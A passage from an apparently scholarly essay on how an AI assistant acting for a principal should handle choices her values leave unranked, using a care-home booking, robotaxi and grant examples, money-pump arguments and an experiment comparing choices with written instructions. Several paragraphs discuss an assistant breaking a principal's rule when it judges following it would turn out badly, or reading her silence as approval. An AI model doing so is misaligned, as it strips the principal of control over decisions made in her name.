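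They then consider someone with no preference between being a lawyer, which pays better, and being a poet, which is more fulfilling. The first gamble makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The second swaps these outcomes and adds a dollar to each. Both gambles offer the same chance of fulfilment, but the second offers more money, so it is better when both of the things she cares about are taken into account.

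This seems to me the better argument, and it applies directly to the die, which matches G on average care and beats it on average closeness. Bales and colleagues' clothing example doesn't undermine it, because a suit is worth much more to someone who has the casual voucher, whereas the care-home scores simply add up. But *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops an impossibility result that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints, so every position must give up at least one.

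The dispute matters less to an assistant than to a philosopher, because LINK's second part requires certainty. Schoenfield accepts that if the two outcomes might be equally good, or one might be better, then on a plausible theory you should choose the sweetened option. The assistant estimated only a 30 per cent chance that A and B were incomparable for the daughter, so it should take any improvement that has no downside.

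### Letting all the places go

Waiting for the daughter to land would leave her father without a home. At least one other option is better, so waiting is not maximal, and a fallback rule should exclude it before choosing among the rest.

The status quo is a better guide when keeping it is one of the options. If the father already had an acceptable place at B, leaving him there tonight would spare him a move that his daughter might reverse tomorrow. But if he were in a hospital bed that he had to leave in the morning, he could not stay where he was.

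In this case, the assistant may do best to avoid choosing. If the homes accept refundable deposits, it could hold both A and B until the daughter lands, which is more reversible than booking A alone. Holding two places keeps another family waiting, which is reasonable for three hours but not for three weeks. If each home insists on a firm booking, the assistant has to choose one.

The one exception is when the daughter has said never to book a home without her approval. The assistant should then let the places go, even though she would probably regret the result. She would have little control if the assistant could break her rule whenever following it seemed likely to turn out badly. To avoid this situation, the assistant should ask her, when she gives the instruction, what to do if nobody can reach her.

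### Weights nobody chose

With any fixed weight, the assistant would rank options that the daughter hasn't ranked. Using the midpoint of her range, 0.5, would let it decide at once, but it would then treat A as half a point better than B, which she doesn't believe.

The midpoint also depends on how the designer writes down the range, even when the principal's preferences stay the same. Suppose another principal's weights on closeness run from 0.2 to 0.6. The midpoint is 0.4, where B scores highest. The designer could instead record how many points of care the principal would trade for a point of closeness, which runs from 0.25 to 1.5. The midpoint of that range is 0.875, which corresponds to a weight of 0.47, where A scores highest.

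Maximising the worst score doesn't require a midpoint, but it still produces a complete ranking, with G first, A second and B third. It can also respond strangely to new information. If the assistant learned that the daughter would never go below a weight of 0.4, A's worst score would rise to 5.6 and the assistant would switch from G to A. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* points out that under maximality or E-admissibility, narrowing the range of weights can remove options but never add them.

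Bales and colleagues call maximin, the general form of this rule, absurdly extreme. They add that in many realistic decisions the worst possible outcome is the same whatever you do, so the rule can't separate the options. That criticism concerns choosers who consider every possible disaster, whereas the assistant considers only the least favourable weighting. The chance of a fire at each home therefore wouldn't make all the homes look the same.

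Minimising regret has a different weakness, because an option the assistant would never book can change its decision. Suppose a superb home at the other end of the country, H, scores (0, 10). At a weight of 0.3 it scores 7, so A's greatest regret doubles to 1.8 points. B's stays at 1.9 and G's at 1.5, while H's is 3.8. Adding H would therefore make the assistant book G instead of A, even though H itself ranks last.

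A better reason to book A is that the assistant earlier put the chance that A is better for the daughter at 50 per cent and the chance that B is better at 20 per cent. This is a guess about her values, and it doesn't require the assistant to pretend that her weight is 0.5. It doesn't work as a general decision rule, though. Francis and Gustafsson show that an assistant that ignored the cases where neither option is better could prefer one gamble to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

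Whichever formula the assistant uses, it should record the booking as a fallback, not as evidence of the daughter's weight.

### Leaving it to chance

If the assistant has no such guess, it could draw lots. Wang, citing the philosopher Thomas Icard, says that randomising is faster, uses fewer resources and may be fairer. The gain in fairness is mostly between homes and between families. A placement service that always broke deadlocks in favour of closeness would fill the nearby homes first, whereas a draw would spread the placements around. It is hard to see how a draw would be fairer for one father and one booking.

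In *Why Be Random?*, Icard imagines a driver at an empty junction who is deciding whether to obey the stop sign or save time and risk a fine. On a familiar Bayesian view, she may toss a coin only if the two options look equally attractive to her, because otherwise she might end up with the one that looks worse. Incomparable options aren't equally attractive, but this reason doesn't rule out tossing a coin between them, because neither is worse.

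Randomising is common in game theory, experimental design and machine learning. *Why Be Random?* (2021) notes that people often explain it by limits on computation, but that this explanation is surprisingly hard to make precise. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) concludes that it is hard to make sense of choosing at random without accepting some difficult consequences.

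Many people also dislike random choice. Shao (2025) cites the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to believe that serious people would settle important decisions by tossing a coin. The daughter might feel that a draw treated her father's home as a trivial matter. That is a good reason for the assistant to prefer any relevant reason it has over a draw, even a weak one, but not to invent one. Chang objects to coin tosses but allows for outside considerations, and an approaching deadline is surely one of them.

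Wang's worry about accountability is no stronger here than in the school case, since the company that chose to randomise would still be answerable. The more practical danger is that a company could send families to homes that pay it commission and say that chance decided, and nobody could tell whether the draw was honest.

To guard against this, the assistant should record the list of homes and the odds before it draws, draw only once, and keep the result. An auditor could then check many draws together. Suppose two homes had equal chances in 100 draws and the one paying commission won 70 of them. Luck would be a very poor explanation, because that home would win at least 70 times in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 100 fair draws.

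### Instructions for an absence

The daughter could have avoided most of these problems with two sentences before she boarded: "If you can't reach me, ask my brother. If he doesn't answer by half past five, take the closer home, as long as we can cancel."

She can give this instruction without having ranked the homes. A tie-break only has to determine what the assistant does, so she can choose closeness without believing that it matters more. She could also ask for a coin toss. Either way, the booking has her authority, which it would lack if the assistant followed a formula supplied by the designer.

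The instruction was meant for homes that are hard to separate, so the assistant should apply it only after removing the homes that her values rule out. If the badly run home C, at (9, 1), were still on the list, "take the closer home" would lead the assistant to choose C for her father, although A is better on every weighting she allows.

Circumstances can also change after she leaves. If inspectors closed a wing of home A that afternoon, it would be foolish to follow her instruction exactly. But an assistant that asks what she would have wanted can find a reason to ignore almost any instruction. It is safer for them to agree on exceptions beforehand, such as a failed inspection or a fee above a certain amount, and for her to name a second person who can decide about anything else.

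Acting first and asking for approval later works well with such an instruction, as long as the daughter can still say no. When she lands, the assistant should tell her what it booked, which rule it used, what else was available and how long she has to cancel. If she doesn't reply, the assistant shouldn't treat her silence as approval, because she may have fallen asleep.

### A car that waits for an answer

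Self-driving cars show what can happen when a system requests human help and nobody answers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

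Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that they are making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If a blackout raises demand to 100 a minute, the backlog after five minutes is 300 requests, and a car that requests help then will wait seven and a half minutes. A company that staffed for the average day would have too few operators during a blackout, when its cars most needed help.

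Engineers already plan for a human who doesn't respond. In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a car that can't continue safely stops, ideally out of traffic. This resembles the rule of taking the most reversible option, since a parked car can set off again. But stopping reduces risk only if the place is suitable and not too many cars do it at once. When a power cut left robotaxis stranded, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car that can't reach its operators won't get an answer however many are on duty.

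Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later began an update to give the cars more context about regional power cuts. Part of the company's response, then, was to help the cars handle the situation themselves. Most of the cars' confirmation requests were about safety and probably had a right answer. A car that requested help with incomparable options would wait in the same queue for a less useful answer.

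### Three seconds or one night

Some choices leave no time even to queue a question for a human. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a wobbling cyclist on a narrow street. It can overtake closely, which puts more risk on the cyclist, or brake sharply, which puts more on its passenger and the car behind. It has three seconds to choose, and the values its designers gave it don't rank the two manoeuvres.

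An office task usually allows more time. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to finish a grant application overnight and goes to bed. The budget turns out to be £10,000 over the limit. The agent could cut a researcher's hours or the travel fund, and nothing she has said indicates which cut she would prefer.

| Fallback rule | Car behind the cyclist | Overnight application |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Other road users can't predict what it will do | Acceptable if she can still change the budget |
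| Status quo | Holding its speed closes the gap | The application stays over the limit |
| Most reversible option | Ease off early, which keeps both manoeuvres open for longer | Save both versions and leave her the choice |
| Midpoint weights | Fast, but nobody approved the trade-off | She may mistake the result for a recommendation |
| Best worst score | Could favour a half-measure, such as braking a little and still overtaking | Could favour cutting £5,000 from each |
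| Least regret | Depends on which manoeuvres the planner lists | Depends on which cuts the agent drafts |
| Advance default | Keep the clearance that the regulator set | "Cut travel first" |
| Act, then seek ratification | Too late for this cyclist | Works if she can replace the application before the deadline |

For the car, a default set in advance is the best of these options, because the regulator has time to consult cyclists and passengers, and other drivers can learn what to expect. Easing off is a sensible supplement, since it may give the conflict time to disappear. A later review can't authorize a risk the cyclist has already run, but it can show that the default needs to change.

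The office agent should first check whether it needs a fallback. If the deadline is nine in the morning and the manager gets up at seven, the agent can prepare both budgets and put the question at the top of her inbox. If the deadline is midnight, it should submit one of them, following any instructions she left, and tell her about the other version it prepared.

Preparing every version works only when there are few hard choices. Three independent choices with two options each produce eight applications, and ten produce 1,024. After the first one or two choices, the agent would do better to finish the parts that every version shares, pick one option for each remaining choice and list those picks on a single page. It should leave until last any step that its principal couldn't undo in the morning, such as telling the researcher that her hours have been cut.

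## What the human's answer should change

Whether the daughter answers at once or only after her plane lands, the assistant has to decide what her reply changes besides the booking. Suppose she says "A" and the assistant books it. A few months later her aunt needs a care home too, and the daughter asks the assistant to find one based on the same two concerns. Home J scores (7, 5) and home K scores (4, 7), so J is better if the weight on closeness is above 0.4 and K is better if it is below. Since the weight can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the two homes are incomparable unless her earlier answer changed something.

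### Preferring, picking and committing

She may have preferred A all along, picked it without a reason, or committed to it in Chang's sense. Each reading has different consequences for her aunt.

| How she came to say "A" | What the assistant should record | J or K? |
|---|---|---|
| She preferred A all along | Her weight on closeness is above 0.43 | J |
| She picked A | Nothing about her weights | Still incomparable |
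| She committed to closeness | From now on, only weights above 0.43 are admissible | J, if the commitment covers her aunt |

The first and third readings can both lead to J, but only the first has implications for past decisions. Suppose in March, when nobody could reach her, the assistant booked her father a week's respite care at a distant home with better nursing. If she already preferred closeness in March, the booking was a mistake and the assistant should check for others like it, but if she committed to closeness only when she chose A, it wasn't.

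A commitment may also be narrower than it looks. If she has committed to seeing her father three evenings a week, the AI can't infer from that how often she wants to see her aunt. She can also withdraw a commitment, but regretting that she reported a preference doesn't make the preference go away.

Her answer "A" is weak evidence about which reading is right. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50 per cent probability that she has a hidden weight somewhere in the range and a 50 per cent probability that she has none and would toss a coin. She would answer "A" 68 per cent of the time if she had a hidden weight and half the time if she tossed a coin, so her answer raises the probability of a hidden weight only to 58 per cent.

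### The unreliability problem

Developers often train AI systems on records of people's choices. As Wang's Lisbon booking illustrated, these records don't show which of the three readings is right. Wang calls this the unreliability problem and argues that such training is reliable only if people have a preference between every pair of options.

In principle, enough carefully labelled data could teach a system how people respond to hard choices. But Wang doubts that ordinary survey respondents could label the cases reliably, and objects that a small group of experts would lack democratic legitimacy. The objection about legitimacy is serious if one model is trained for everybody. It matters less for an assistant with one principal, because the daughter is the right person to label her own answers, if she can.

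Wang also considers a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to align AI systems with the norms of their role instead of with preferences. A placement adviser's norms might require considering both family contact and nursing. Wang replies that options can be incomparable under such norms too, and these norms wouldn't rank A and B.

Collecting more choices may not solve the problem either. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, testing whether someone's choices fit a preference at all becomes computationally hard. The care-home assistant avoids much of this difficulty by assuming that her values consist of two criteria and a range of weights, but that assumption could be wrong.

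### Past choices against written instructions

The daughter could instead describe what she wants in words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 267 people in the United States. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with their earlier choices visible as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, which served as the benchmark.

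Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices. One had only the participant's first 13 choices and the other had only the written instructions. The participant's bonus could depend on either agent's decisions, so the participant had a reason to write useful instructions.

| What the agent had | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
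| A description written by Claude from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically significant but small. Two choices could be enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions. Claude's descriptions did almost as well as the choices, which suggests that the information can be put into words but people struggle to do so. The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's descriptions.

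Choices had the largest advantage for people who often violated expected utility theory, for example by preferring the safer of two gambles but switching to the riskier one when both chances of winning were reduced by the same proportion. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences may have more dimensions and so be harder to put into words. The same could be true of someone torn between visits and nursing.

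However, participants always had to choose a lottery and couldn't say that neither was better. An agent therefore got the same credit for correctly guessing an arbitrary choice as for predicting a preference. If someone made a fifth of her new choices by tossing a coin, even an agent that knew all her preferences would match only 90 per cent of her choices on average. The experiment shows that past choices help to predict what people will do, but predicting that the daughter will say "A" again doesn't show that she values closeness more than nursing.

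People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to choose one of the two agents to act for them, 56 per cent of those for whom the choice made a difference chose the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

### The danger of learning nothing

The assistant can't tell why she said "A", but if it therefore learns nothing from her answers, her father can end up with a worse room than he started with. Suppose he has a reserved room at home A, in the wing with the extra night nurse. Call this option A+, at (8, 4.5). On Monday home B offers a room, and the assistant asks whether she would like to swap. She says yes, and another family takes the A+ room. On Tuesday home A offers a room in a wing without the extra nurse. The assistant asks again, and she swaps B for A.

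Both answers were permissible, yet the daughter ends up with A, which is worse than A+ at every admissible weight. This is the same kind of loss as in the example adapted from Broome, except that she now approves each step. If she answers each day using whichever admissible weight comes to mind, she will make the first swap 21 per cent of the time and the second 68 per cent, so about one family in seven that received these offers would make both swaps.

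The loss can grow with repeated swaps. Suppose the homes take turns making offers, and each new room has a care score half a point below that home's previous one. After 18 swaps, her father would be in a home with a care score of zero, although every swap was between incomparable options. She would surely notice long before then, but a traveller whose assistant keeps rebooking small things might not notice the losses adding up.

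Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump, because a trader could charge for each swap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such sequences to argue that rational people must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this pump to Chang and points out that it is "non-forcing". The daughter's preferences allowed her to refuse either swap, so they didn't force her to lose anything. But they also allowed her to accept both, and asking her each time didn't prevent the loss.

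Recording her answers as ties wouldn't help. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that treating "no preference" as "equally good" leads to contradictions. If A+ tied with B and B tied with A, then A+ would also tie with A, and the night nurse would be worth nothing.

The assistant could accept a swap only if the new home is better than the current one. That would have kept A+, but it can also block an improvement. If her father starts at A, and only B's residents can later transfer to A+, an assistant that refuses B because it isn't better than A will prevent him from ever reaching A+.

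### Remembering what she turned down

Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss without ranking A and B: if you have turned down an option, don't later choose anything worse than it. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. It applies to whole plans and permits a plan only if it passes two tests:

1. The plan is acceptable now. No available plan is better, and it isn't equally as good as a plan that the chooser has eliminated for being worse than another. This is Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*.
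2. No acceptable plan that was available earlier was better than this one.

If the assistant knows on Monday what home A will offer on Tuesday, it has three plans to compare.

| Plan | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A+ | 5.55 | 6.95 | Yes |
| Swap A+ for B and stay there | 6.10 | 4.90 | Yes |
| Swap A+ for B, then B for A | 5.20 | 6.80 | No, because A+ is better at every weight |

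Suppose the assistant takes B. On Tuesday, A and B both pass the first test, because neither is better than the other. A fails the second test because A+ was available on Monday, so the assistant stays with B.

The rule also allows going through B to reach a better room. If B's residents can transfer to A+, the plan to stay at A fails the first test, because a plan ending at A+ is available.

Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never settles for an outcome when it could foresee a better one, and never has to choose against its preferences. The further question is whether the rule gradually completes those preferences, so that the agent ends up behaving as if it had ranked everything. The answer depends on what the agent foresees:

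- **It knows what offers may come.** Petersen and Eric Chen argue informally that nothing changes. A+ and B were both permissible on Monday, and A never was.
- **An unforeseen offer involves only options it already knew about.** Petersen proves that it can still choose freely among the options that were permissible before.
- **An unforeseen offer brings a new option.** The agent may lose some freedom, but only up to a limit.

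If home A's second offer is a surprise, the daughter's case belongs to the last kind. On Monday the assistant compared A+ with B, and on Tuesday it has to choose between A and B. It now reliably keeps B over A although neither is better, which Petersen calls trammelling. But trammelling can't affect every choice. If the available options are incomparable with one another and no other option is better than any of them, the agent can still choose freely between them. The assistant could therefore still choose either A+ or B if it faced that choice later.

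Petersen also proves that the number of options left open is at least the number of "comparability classes", groups whose members are all comparable with one another but not with members of other groups. That result doesn't apply to the care homes, because they don't divide into such groups. A home at (3, 4) is worse than both A and B, so it is comparable with each, but A and B aren't comparable with each other.

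In the comments on Petersen's post, John Wentworth objects that an agent following the rule in effect picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that a choice doesn't reveal a preference, since the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. Suppose the assistant keeps B on Tuesday and later faces a new choice between A+ and a slightly improved B. Under Petersen's rule it may still take either, whereas it would have to take the improved B if it had come to rank B at least as high as A+.

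The rule needs adjusting for an assistant that acts for someone else, because the assistant shouldn't veto what the daughter decides. She may want A on Tuesday because she has visited B and hated it. The assistant should remind her that she gave up a better room at the same home, check whether that room is still free, and then do as she asks.

Second, the rule may permit none of the remaining options. If B withdraws its room on Wednesday, only A is left. Both A and having no home are worse than A+, which she turned down, so Thornley's policy forbids both. His argument that the policy never forces anyone to act against their preferences assumes that they know all the offers in advance. When an unexpected event removes every permitted option, the assistant should ignore what she turned down and book A.

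### The danger of learning too much

The pump works when the daughter has no definite weight on closeness, so recording one would also have stopped it. If she had swapped A+ for B because her weight was below 0.38, B would have been better than A on Tuesday too.

Suppose she was exhausted when she first chose between A and B, and tapped A because it was at the top of the screen. An assistant that treats that tap as a preference will rule out every weight below 0.43. It will then book J for her aunt without asking, since J is better at all the remaining weights. The share of random pairs it flags as incomparable also falls, from 24 to 17 per cent.

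Later answers narrow the range further. Suppose she tosses a coin in each hard case, and the weight at which the two options tie is equally likely to be anywhere in the assistant's remaining range. Each answer then halves the width of the range on average. After five answers, the width falls from 0.4 to about 0.01, and the assistant flags fewer than one pair in a hundred. It now behaves as though it knows her weight almost exactly, even though the coin tosses determined that weight and her values still permit everything from 0.3 to 0.7.

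Wang's ensemble can't detect the mistake if the assistant draws its weightings from the narrowed range. The daughter probably won't notice it either, because she no longer gets the questions that would reveal it.

### Precedents

The assistant can treat an answer as a precedent, meaning a decision that also settles later cases of a certain kind. The simplest safeguard is to ask her whether it should. After she says "A", the assistant could write, "Is this just for your dad's home, or should I favour closer homes in future?" If she picked A arbitrarily, she can say "just this one", and the assistant leaves her weights unchanged. If she says "in future", the assistant doesn't need to know whether she is reporting a preference or making a commitment.

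The extra question takes up her time, and a tired person can answer it carelessly too. The assistant can reduce these problems by showing her an example of how it would apply a precedent. "I would have chosen J over K for your aunt without asking" is easier to judge than a weight of 0.43.

Precedents could also expire. If a traveller's assistant makes 50 bookings a year and 24 per cent are hard, it would ask her 12 times a year. If one answer settled all such bookings for three months, the assistant would ask four times a year, and a careless answer would last three months at most. But a considered commitment would expire just as soon as a careless answer, so the assistant should remind her before a precedent lapses and let her renew it.

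The assistant should, however, keep the list of options she turned down for as long as her father might still move. If it deleted the list every night, the swap from A+ to B to A would again look harmless on Tuesday.

Finally, the assistant could keep a log that she can revise. An entry might read, "Chose A over B for Dad. Your words: 'A, I suppose.' Treated as a pick. Applies to this booking only." If she had made up her mind about visiting, she could correct the entry, and the assistant would narrow the range of weights from then on.

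| What the assistant keeps | Tuesday's offer of A | After a careless answer | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She may lose by accepting it | No effect on later choices | A question in every hard case |
| A weight from every answer | It stays with B | Affects later choices indefinitely | None at first |
| Options she turned down | It stays with B or warns her | No effect on her weights | A question in every hard case |
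| Those options and precedents she confirms | It stays with B or warns her | Lasts only if she confirms it | An extra question after some answers |
| The same, with expiry dates | It stays with B or warns her | Lasts until the precedent expires | Occasional renewals |
| The same, with a log | It stays with B or warns her | Lasts until it expires or she corrects it | Time spent reading |

Ellis and Huang's results give some support to a written log, since Claude's descriptions predicted people's choices nearly as well as the choices themselves did. But the quality of a description depended on which model wrote it. GPT-5.4's descriptions did no better than the participants' own instructions, yet GPT-5.4 matched 74 per cent of choices when it worked from Claude's descriptions.

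The experiment didn't test whether people could correct a description of themselves, and there is reason to doubt they could, because they were poor judges of which agent suited them. The daughter might read "you value frequent visits above nursing", find it plausible and leave it unchanged even if it's wrong. The log should therefore show the homes she compared and what she wrote, so that she can check the assistant's interpretation against them.

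The assistant also needs to know whether choices or instructions take priority when they conflict. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. A daughter who writes "nursing matters most" but keeps choosing closer homes could therefore get different bookings depending on which model her assistant runs on. For a serious decision, the assistant should point out the conflict to her before relying on either her choices or her instructions.
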